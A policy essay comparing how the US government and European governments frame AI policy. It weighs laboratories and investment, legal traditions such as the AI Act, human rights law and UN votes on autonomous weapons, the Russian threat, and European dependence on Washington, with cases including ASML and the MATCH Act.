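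But Mistral is too small to give France a realistic hope of winning. Stanford HAI estimates Mistral's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $400 million, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. These estimates are rough and run only to early 2026.

Musk's xAI is a more telling comparison because its revenue was about $428 million, almost the same as Mistral's. Revenue therefore can't explain why xAI is a serious competitor at the frontier and Mistral is not. xAI has far more capital behind it. SpaceX plans to invest up to $88 billion in 2026, about 20 times all private investment in French AI companies in 2025, although some of that will presumably go to rockets and satellites.

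The American race framing would also be an odd choice for a French politician because it divides the world between American and Chinese technology. A French minister who adopted it would have to support American companies such as OpenAI. When Lecornu announced the move away from Palantir, he was worried about an American partner. France is competing too, but it counts the United States among the countries it has to catch up with.

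### China has strong laboratories and talks about cooperation

China is the hardest case for this explanation. Chinese laboratories release far more notable models than European ones do, and some of their open-weight models are among the best. If having strong laboratories led governments to talk about winning, the Chinese government should talk about AI much as the US government does.

The ambitions of a country's laboratories evidently do not automatically become its government's official language. In international forums, China signed three of the general summit declarations, and at Shenzhen Xi, not Trump, urged coordination on safety. At home, the Chinese government has set no target for AGI, even though Alibaba and DeepSeek talk openly about such goals.

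One reply is that China talks about cooperation because it is behind. Its largest known weakness is computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A government in this position gains little by announcing a race it may lose, and any agreement to slow down would hold back the leader most.

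This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the original explanation with one in which a country's rank matters more than whether it has laboratories. It also doesn't fit the United States very well, because American officials have called for a race both when they thought China was level and when they thought it was far behind.

Another reply is that Beijing's statements abroad are a poor guide to what it does at home, since a government can urge coordination at a summit and still press its companies to move quickly. Abiri finds that officials and companies in both China and the United States cite their countries' rivalry to argue against regulation. If that is right, the two governments differ more in what they tell foreigners than in how they treat their own companies.

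Official language also reflects politics. American companies can campaign openly for the policies they want and help persuade the government to share their fears. Chinese companies have much less freedom to do so, and the Communist Party decides how China presents itself.

### Ambition and values

Money explains the differences in ambition well. Anton Leicht estimated that an allied attempt to catch up at the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is more than twice the InvestAI target, but less than what four American companies will spend in 2026 alone. European governments that do not promise to win are being realistic about what they can afford.

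Laboratories and money are a much weaker explanation of why the United States stresses speed and its European allies stress responsible use. The United States already had most of the world's leading laboratories when the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020 and when American diplomats promoted similar rules in 2023.

The financial gap widened as the two sides' views of AI diverged. Growth rates reported by Stanford HAI imply that private AI investment in the United States was about $110 billion in 2024, less than six times Europe's. In 2025 it was nearly 14 times Europe's. But JD Vance gave his Paris speech in February 2025, before investors had spent most of that year's money. By then the United States had a new president, while the balance of laboratories was much the same as under Biden.

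A more sophisticated version of the explanation is that Europeans get the protection of the AI Act while foreigners bear most of the cost, because its requirements for the most capable models fall mainly on American companies. When the rules threatened to burden Mistral and Aleph Alpha as well, the French and German governments asked for softer ones. This probably explains much of how governments regulate AI companies.

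This explanation works less well for military AI, because a country that restricts its own army is itself put at a disadvantage. If Dutch lawyers keep an unreviewed targeting program out of service, the Netherlands saves nothing, and its soldiers have to fight without the program and might lose a battle as a result.

Countries without frontier laboratories also disagree with each other about military AI. Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states have none and did not endorse the declaration in Spain, while Britain and France, the European countries with the closest ties to frontier development, did. The laboratories do not always favour fewer limits. Anthropic has one of the world's best, and its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to drop two limits from its contract.

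## Do different legal traditions explain the gap?

Laboratories and money explain little of why Europeans put more weight on testing, rights and human responsibility, so law may be the better explanation. European officials may simply be repeating what their law requires. When a Belgian official approves a new AI system, statutes require an assessment before anyone uses it, and a human rights court may review the decision afterwards. An American official relies more on contracts, presidential orders and, outside the military, the threat of lawsuits.

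If this explanation is right, governments with the same law should take similar positions, and those positions should change about as slowly as law does.

### What the AI Act requires and where it stops

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document how it built and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their makers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

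The Act's military and national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. If an army lends its drone software to the police to watch a border, the Act applies to the police's use. The exclusion also refers to systems, not general-purpose models, so a company that sells a frontier model on the open market appears to keep its duties even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. The ministry can benefit from the tests the company had to run, but the Act does not require it to run its own.

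The Act therefore can't be the direct source of what European defence ministries say about AI. The dates don't fit well either. When NATO adopted its six principles in October 2021, the Act was a six-month-old proposal, and the Pentagon's own principles were already more than a year old.

EU law does limit military AI through funding. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. A company can't use the fund to develop a drone that finds and kills soldiers on its own, but it can use the fund to develop defences against one. National governments may still pay for such a drone themselves.

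### Two treaties from Strasbourg

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Governments that join the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people whose rights AI violates a way to complain. They must apply these duties to their public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies.

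The convention is weak evidence for a difference in legal tradition. It leaves out national defence and allows exemptions for national security. The United States also helped negotiate it, and the Biden administration signed it the day it opened for signature, as did Britain and the EU.

The Council's older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, matters more to soldiers. It binds every European member of NATO, but not the United States or Canada. It protects the right to life and can oblige a government to investigate deaths its forces cause abroad.

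In 2009, for example, a German colonel near Kunduz in Afghanistan ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized. The bombs killed dozens of people, including two sons of Abdul Hanan, who took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court ruled that Germany was obliged to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately.

If the colonel had used an AI program that classified everyone around the tankers as an insurgent, German prosecutors would have needed to know what the program showed him, when and on what basis. A European ministry therefore has a legal reason to insist on software that keeps such records. NATO calls this traceability, and NSPM-11 does not require it.

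An American family in Hanan's position would have little chance in court. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence makes an exception for combat, and judges usually leave the choice of military targets to the president and commanders. American forces investigate civilian deaths, but they answer mostly to their own superiors. So the idea that Americans rely on liability where Europeans rely on rights doesn't describe their armed forces very well.

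It isn't clear how far the European Convention on Human Rights applies in a large war. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights declined to apply most of the convention to the active phase of the fighting between Russia and Georgia, but in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for unlawful attacks in Ukraine. A European military lawyer can't be sure which approach the court would take to a war in Lithuania.

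The Convention is still the best legal explanation for European caution about military AI. But the Pentagon also included traceability in its ethical principles in 2020, although it does not answer to a European court. A government can evidently want such records for its own reasons, such as finding out why a system failed.

### The Pentagon's directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. All such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not ban any type of weapon.

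The 2023 version instead relies on approval by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and a similar group must approve them before soldiers receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that operators can switch it off. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

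A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship is exempt from this review as long as an operator supervises it. The army could use a drone that searches a town for armed men only if officials gave both approvals. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit such a drone altogether because it targets people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

This fits the theory that Americans prefer executive direction, but the directive also requires prior assessment and names the people who must carry it out. On paper, its procedural requirements are stricter than anything in NATO's six principles. Its weakness is that the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The EU, by contrast, needs the agreement of its Parliament and member governments to change the AI Act.

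### The votes in New York

Autonomous weapons are a good test of the legal explanation because governments have voted on them repeatedly in the UN General Assembly. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show each government's official position.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did the US oppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible military AI, committee vote, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | No |
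| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | No |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Yes |

Only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft on responsible military AI, according to the United Nations. A month later, Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons drew similarly broad support (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024), with North Korea, Russia and Belarus voting against it.

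By the following autumn the United States had changed sides. It opposed several UN resolutions on military AI, as did Russia (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution on autonomous weapons passed easily in December (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

The two resolutions on autonomous weapons differed, which may explain part of the change in the American vote. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations. The 2025 one asked governments to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and its preamble recalls the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding two-tier instrument. Under this approach, governments would ban some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects nobody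 can predict, and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they operate. An administration that dislikes new treaties had more to object to in 2025. But that administration also took office between the two votes, and the American law of war was the same in both years.

France's vote on a United Nations resolution is also hard to explain by legal tradition. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9, and the United Nations lists France and Russia among the opponents. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of these weapons. France had promised this in 2022, together with the United States and Britain, so it can hardly have objected to the principle. It presumably didn't want countries without nuclear weapons to tell it how to command its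 own. Its interests as a nuclear power seem to have mattered more than a European preference for rules.

### A treaty or something weaker

Support for the yearly resolution remained high in 2026, when 163 states voted for it in committee. Negotiators also met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. But they agreed on a text in September, with the Netherlands chairing, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They had to decide in November whether to turn it into binding rules.

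The United States opposed this. In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarizes, it proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Its lawyers argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy used well can reduce danger to civilians. They added that governments can update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it.

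The point about separate rules is a good one. If Belgium ratified a treaty and the United States did not, a joint headquarters would have to plan around another difference between their forces. The argument about speed is less convincing, because governments can also drop non-binding rules quickly, as the American refusal to sign in Spain suggests.

Russia was the main obstacle at the UN talks on AI weapons in Geneva. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether the accord would be binding. The Trump administration resisted binding rules in the same week that it accepted, in Trump's understanding with Xi, a broad principle of human involvement.

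About 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states halfway through the conference. Its often-quoted figure of 130 is probably higher because it includes governments that declared their support elsewhere. More than 70 countries had said they were ready to move on to negotiations.

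### Same law, different votes

Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. Three are European, but only Belgium belongs to NATO.

Other European countries have been much less keen. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye among the countries that abstained on the 2024 resolution, even though it didn't commit anyone to a treaty. Ukraine also abstained. Britain did not abstain, but its government told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that existing humanitarian law was the right framework for these weapons, which is close to the American position.

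The European Convention on Human Rights binds all these countries, and the AI Act also applies to the five that are EU members. If European law made governments want strict limits on autonomous weapons, Poland should want them about as much as Austria does.

The older division between common law and civil law may matter more, but countries' positions don't consistently follow it. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, judges develop much of the law case by case, while civil-law countries such as France and Germany rely more on comprehensive codes. A British or American lawyer might therefore trust general principles to cover a new weapon, and a French one might want written rules. Yet Ireland, which has common law, proposed the treaty talks, and Poland, which has civil law, abstained. Canada has common law, no AI Act and no European court above it, but it signed the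 declaration in Spain that the United States refused to sign.

Governments can also give up legal commitments when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They had belonged to it for years, and their legal traditions had not changed.

Legal tradition doesn't make Europeans support every global rule on civilian AI. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in discussing AI for development. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

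### American rules and European delays

State laws make American law on frontier AI look less unusual. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will require similar plans from January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a comparable law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

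These laws are much narrower than the AI Act, but they cover some of the same ground as its rules for the most capable models. So American legislators can write rules that require public documents and outside checks before anyone has been harmed. Federal officials have resisted these state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Part of the apparent difference between American and European law is therefore a disagreement among Americans about who should make the rules.

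California and the European Union have both written detailed rules for AI companies, but California has no authority over how the Pentagon uses AI, and the EU has none over how the Polish army does. This makes civilian AI law a weaker explanation for the difference in how defence ministries talk about AI.

The EU has been trying to loosen its rules. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal suggests that the EU's priorities are changing, but it does little to loosen the rules for frontier AI because it leaves the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

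Europe also uses liability, the supposedly American method. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, but from 9 December 2026 member states must apply a revised directive that lets people claim damages for harm caused by defective software, including AI.

### Level and growth

Law explains a good deal of the lasting difference over civilian AI. The EU has a binding statute with large fines and the United States does not, so European officials who mention prior assessment are often describing what their job requires. Law explains less of the difference in defence. The European Convention on Human Rights gives ministries a reason to keep records and investigate deaths, and the European Defence Fund has a rule on human control. But the United States developed many of the same safeguards under its own law, and Europeans who share a legal system disagree about how far to go.

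Law explains almost none of the gap's growth after 2024. The US government changed its position on military AI within about a year, without any relevant change in US statutes or treaty obligations.

The form of the law helped determine how quickly each government could change course. A new president can rewrite Pentagon orders in months, while changing the AI Act requires a long EU negotiation. But NATO's principles are no harder to abandon than an American directive, and European governments have kept them. Poland and the Baltic states also kept them but did not join the declaration in Spain, and nothing in their law explains that combination.

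## Do the Russian threat and reliance on Washington explain the gap?

Poland and the Baltic states have much the same laws as Germany and the Netherlands, yet they did not join the declaration on military AI issued in Spain. They border Russia and rely on American soldiers to help defend them. So a government's language about AI may depend on which enemy it fears or what it needs from Washington.

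### A race needs a rival

American planners worry most about China, while most of their European counterparts worry more about Russia. Chinese laboratories could plausibly overtake American ones, but Russia has none near the frontier. A Finnish minister therefore has less reason to fear losing an AI race to Moscow than to fear that Russia will build more drones and shells than Finland's allies can. This is a simple and probably good explanation of why few Europeans have adopted the American race framing.

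Europeans do worry about China, but mainly about its exports and its hold over supply chains. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, describes a "major hawkish turn" in the EU, which is preparing new trade measures against China, but still considers European policy defensive. European governments don't share Washington's interest in undermining China's AI industry. The EU even benefits when Chinese companies compete with the closed American models, because a cheap Chinese model can give European manufacturers a second supplier.

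European countries also differ among themselves. In 2024 Germany exported more to China, relative to the size of its economy, than any other EU member, according to CER (2024), a European think tank, and it was reluctant to accept new American demands on chip technology. Lithuania took a bigger risk in 2021 by letting Taiwan open an office under its own name, and China blocked Lithuanian goods in response.

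Washington and Brussels have cooperated closely on technology when they agreed about the enemy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they drew up a common list of goods to keep out of Russian hands, including microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) contrasts this with their much harder talks about China. The governments, laws and companies were the same in both cases, which suggests that their view of the threat matters a lot.

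But fear of Russia can't explain why Europeans talk about responsible use. If it did, the countries closest to Russia would talk about it most. Yet of the five that decided to leave the landmine treaty, only Finland signed in Spain. If anything, the threat seems to make governments less willing to limit their weapons.

### Drones before AGI

In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Allied fighter jets shot some of them down with missiles that cost many times as much as the drones. An air force can't do this every night for long, because it would run out of missiles before Russia ran out of drones.

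A war nearby makes the next two years matter more than the next ten. Poland's air defence, for example, needs cheap interceptors, radars that can spot small aircraft, and factories that can replace what its units fire. AGI might one day help to design all of these, but nobody can say when, and someone would still have to build them.

Such a war also creates demand for AI, mostly for small models. When jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, an onboard program can keep following a vehicle for the last few hundred metres. The jammed drone can't reach a data centre either, so the program has to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, and a frontier model would be too large for that.

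American officials also want drones, so wanting drones doesn't stop a government from pursuing frontier AI if it can pay for both. Europeans are still short of more basic equipment. The Hague Insider (2026) reported in December that NATO's top commander was struggling to find more air defence systems for the eastern flank, despite urgent requests from Poland and Romania.

Cyber defence is the main exception because it needs the newest models. The Russian threat therefore gives Estonia a strong reason to want frontier models, but much less reason to build one.

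### The 5 per cent target

At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's leaders promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, including the forces and weapons NATO asks each country to provide. Up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes, such as stronger bridges, protected networks, innovation and the arms industry.

The EU countries in NATO have a combined GDP of roughly €17 trillion, so one extra percentage point of GDP comes to about €170 billion a year. Anton Leicht's estimate of what it would cost allies to catch up at the AI frontier works out at about €110 billion a year. Europe's lack of a frontier laboratory is partly a matter of priorities, because governments have found, or at least promised, comparable sums for something they consider more urgent.

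The target favours equipment that NATO's planners can count. An air defence battery helps a country meet the alliance's requests, and Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said that same month that the alliance needed a 400 per cent increase in air and missile defence. A data centre might qualify under the 1.5 per cent for related spending if a government could show that it strengthened defence. A laboratory that might produce a useful model in four years is much harder to count towards the target.

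Before he took office, Trump demanded that NATO members spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence. European leaders agreed partly to keep him committed to the alliance, so their spending target reflects their reliance on Washington as well as the threat from Russia.

### Echo or hedge?

The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1984 that allies fear both abandonment, in which the protector fails to help them, and entrapment, in which the protector drags them into a conflict they don't want. An ally can reduce the risk of abandonment by showing loyalty, but this increases the risk of entrapment.

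A government that fears losing American protection or technology can echo Washington by adopting its language, buying its products and joining its initiatives, or it can hedge by building or buying alternatives in case Washington lets it down. Since dependence could explain either choice, it is a useful explanation only if we can say beforehand which one to expect.

In March 2025, the month after JD Vance's combative speech in Paris, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, its headquarters for running military operations. The purchase seems to echo the American position. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and helps staff plan operations. NATO said the purchase took six months and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history.

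NATO had practical reasons to choose Maven. American forces already used it, and the alliance wanted a working product quickly. An American officer has also always commanded NATO's operations. A headquarters that relies on the United States for its commander and much of its intelligence gains little independence by avoiding American software. By contrast, France's domestic intelligence service, which is trying to replace Palantir, is not led by an American and can turn to a French supplier.

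Some governments cooperate with Washington on AI while resisting it on related issues. On 23 June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to sign Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply chains behind AI. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that Sjoerdsma's main purpose was to lobby against a bill that would hurt ASML, the country's most valuable company. A few weeks earlier, his government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the Dutch login system for public services. The cabinet feared that US law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands.

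Canada behaved similarly that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded to the June access order by calling on Canada to "build out and diversify" (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, but it still backed the idea of a US-led AI coalition at the G7 summit.

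These cases suggest that an ally is more likely to echo Washington when it has no substitute for what the United States provides. France can hedge because it can replace a data analysis program, but Estonia can't replace the American army. Loyalty also depends on what an ally must give up, since signing a declaration requires little of a government, while losing a large export market is expensive.

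An ally also has less reason to echo Washington's framing if loyalty brings no benefit. Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025 put Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states under stricter limits on AI chips than other EU members, although Calcara notes that they had vigorously supported many American security initiatives. The June access order also made no exception for loyal allies.

Europe relied on American technology nearly as much in 2024 as in 2026, but European governments were more confident in 2024 that Washington would not use that dependence against them. GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* links American policy on Ukraine and Greenland to Europe's growing sense of vulnerability. This loss of confidence explains the timing of Europe's turn towards AI sovereignty better than differences in law or AI laboratories do. It can't explain why Washington changed its policy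 on responsible use, since the United States doesn't depend on European protection.

### Chip controls and "managed interdependence"

Calcara, writing with Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE, expects the relationship to drift into "managed interdependence". The two sides would still need each other, but they would bargain over one dispute at a time, with unequal leverage and no common strategy.

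American chip controls, for example, are aimed mostly at China, but they also apply to European companies that use American parts or software, and those companies risk fines if they break the rules. The diffusion rule also threatened to divide the EU's single market, because a German company with data centres in Munich and Warsaw could have faced different American limits on the chips in each.

Trump repealed that rule, but Europeans were then affected by his bargaining with Beijing. In September 2025 his administration extended its export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, which hurt European factories as well. Trump and Xi settled the matter in October without the Europeans. Trump later said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip close to the best available, in return for 25 per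 cent of the sales.

A European minister who had restricted trade with China at Washington's request could feel foolish after such a deal. Calcara's first barrier to closer cooperation is that US policy is unpredictable, because officials use the same controls to protect national security, help American industry and win concessions from other countries. The second is that the EU has no common position on China. The third is that Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests and treats these countries as "export destinations". Calcara thinks this is worse under Trump but also criticises Biden for it.

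The EU could remove part of the second barrier itself. Its members control their own exports, and some have insisted that the Commission has no role. This lets Washington negotiate with each government separately.

Calcara suggests starting with older chips, such as those in cars and household appliances. American and European manufacturers both fear that cheap Chinese chips will drive them out of business, so their governments want much the same thing. He also proposes a small, informal group to share information about smuggling and coordinate enforcement. Such a group would be useful, but it would consist of officials, and the most serious threat to a European chip company in late 2026 came from Congress.

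### What ASML's monopoly is worth

Calcara thinks Europe has leverage but has trouble using it. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, goes further and argues that Europe is both a vast market for American technology and a co-producer of it. Bosticco accepts the race with China and argues that, to win it, Washington should offer its allies a stake in the result instead of exploiting their dependence.

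ASML is the best example of a co-producer. The Dutch company is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Factories need these machines to produce the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If ASML stopped delivering them, American AI companies would eventually run short of new chips.

The Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn (2026) proposes in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* that the United States should get no more ASML machines if Europe has no access to advanced American models. If that fails, he wants Europe to talk to China.

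If the Dutch government followed his advice and stopped delivering chipmaking machines to American factories, no American model would stop working that day. The existing machines would keep printing chips, and a shortage would develop only as factories failed to expand. Much of the production for American AI companies takes place in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan too. They could make the threat more immediate by refusing to service machines already in use, but this would hurt chip buyers everywhere, including in Europe.

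Washington could answer much faster. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that ASML develops and builds the light source for these machines in San Diego. If the US government blocked exports of that light source, ASML could not finish a machine for anyone. European customers could not keep the company in business, because they provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025. American officials could also cut off access to AI models again, as they did within a few hours in June.

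Washington has so far pressed the Netherlands over ASML more often than the Netherlands has pressed Washington. In 2019 the Dutch government withdrew the licence to export ASML's most advanced machines to China after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. In 2023 it restricted exports of more equipment, again in line with American policy.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further. According to Casteels, it would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their export controls with America's. If they did not, Washington would extend its own controls to any machine with a single American component, which covers nearly everything ASML makes. That would stop the company from selling the affected machines to Chinese chipmakers and from servicing those it had already sold them.

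ASML expects about a fifth of its sales this year to come from China. The US bill to curb its sales would not ruin the company, since demand for AI chips helped raise its third-quarter profit to €5 billion, from €2.1 billion a year earlier. But the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

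The Netherlands also has to consider how China would react. In 2025 the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Reiners thinks Beijing might well make an example of the Netherlands again if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China. Snyder called this kind of risk entrapment, though he was writing about allies being drawn into wars rather than trade disputes.

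The Dutch have hedged more firmly as the bill has come closer to passing. In late November, Sjoerdsma said he was working against it with the European Commission, Germany and France. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that the Dutch government would also consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill became law. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then criticised the bill beside President Macron in Paris, and on 4 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he would appeal directly to Congress.

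Even so, Dutch politicians have used an American argument. Members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). They presumably chose the argument most likely to persuade Americans, so allies may use the race framing without believing in it.

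Congress has tied the bill to the annual defence bill, with a vote due in mid-December. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reports that the bill is almost certain to pass as long as the two stay together. Reiners notes that the White House could still decide how strictly to apply it. That would give the Dutch something to negotiate about, but also a reason to stay on good terms with Trump.

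ASML's monopoly probably gives the Netherlands enough leverage to get a hearing in Washington and perhaps to soften a US measure. Using that leverage to force Washington to share its best models would be much riskier, because the Dutch would be hurt sooner than the Americans and have fewer ways to recover.

### Three coalitions on offer

Washington and the AI companies have offered allies ways to turn their dependence into something more predictable.

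AI executives proposed their US-led coalition at the G7 summit on 17 June 2026, while the access order was in force. According to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted it to cover structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint responses to risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing standards.

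Allies would gain a recognised route to the best models. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described common standards as a "pathway" to continued access. In return, allies would accept American leadership on the rules and keep China out of the chip trade. For the Netherlands, excluding China could mean giving up the sales it is trying to protect from the MATCH Act.

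The companies had an interest in the plan, since Anthropic could not sell its newest models to anyone that day. But their interest matched that of President Macron, who planned to push for European access to the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). On the same day, China's foreign minister called for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026).

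Pax Silica has advanced further. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure less dependent on China. It had seven signatories at launch and 25 by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on the same day as the Netherlands, while Europeans were still cut off from Anthropic's newest models. Only two months earlier, Calcara had listed the EU's absence from Pax Silica as a sign of distance.

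Pax Silica offers members access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from chips to applications, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that this access came with no licensing requirements. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also mentions better coordination and new opportunities for European business. Members are asked to coordinate their supply chains with Washington's and rely less on China's. That suits most European governments, which already want to depend less on Chinese minerals.

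Membership may have earned European governments some goodwill, but it has given them little protection from American restrictions so far. Britain signed at the launch, but the June access order still shut out British users. Singapore signed too, and in November the Commerce Department put it on a list of five countries that need licences for advanced American chips. The Netherlands and Japan are also members, and they are the two countries with 150 days to comply under the MATCH Act.

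The Trusted Tech Alliance is a group of companies, so it can't make promises on behalf of a government. Microsoft, Ericsson, Anthropic, SAP, Nokia and ten others launched it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. They committed to principles such as transparent management, secure development, independent assessment and data protection. They want customers to judge suppliers more by how they behave than by where they come from.

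An allied ministry could write these principles into its contracts and check whether suppliers follow them. The principles would help against a careless or dishonest company, but not against a government order. Anthropic had belonged to the alliance for four months when it received the Commerce Department's letter, and it had to comply the same day.

Some European members of the alliance are hedging as well. Ericsson, Nokia and SAP helped found the Tech Creators Coalition, along with ASML, Airbus, BMW, Mistral and Siemens. The coalition held its first summit in Paris on 2 December to attract investment and make the EU less dependent on other countries.

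## Is the difference as large as official language suggests?

Dutch members of parliament borrowed an American argument about the technological lead to persuade Congress. Other officials choose their words for an audience too, so the gap between Washington and its allies may be larger or smaller than official documents suggest.

### Four official texts compared

The table compares four texts: NSPM-11, the 2025 American Action Plan, the public version of NATO's current AI strategy from 2024, and the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), which is the main document of the EU's sovereignty package.

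A text gets a "yes" only if it contains the word in question or makes the point outright, so "strategic competitors" does not count as naming China. To get a "yes" for accountability, the text has to require that people answer for how AI is used, and for allies, it has to include something for them to do, buy or receive. The coding covers only the first three sections of the EU document, which make the general case for the package.

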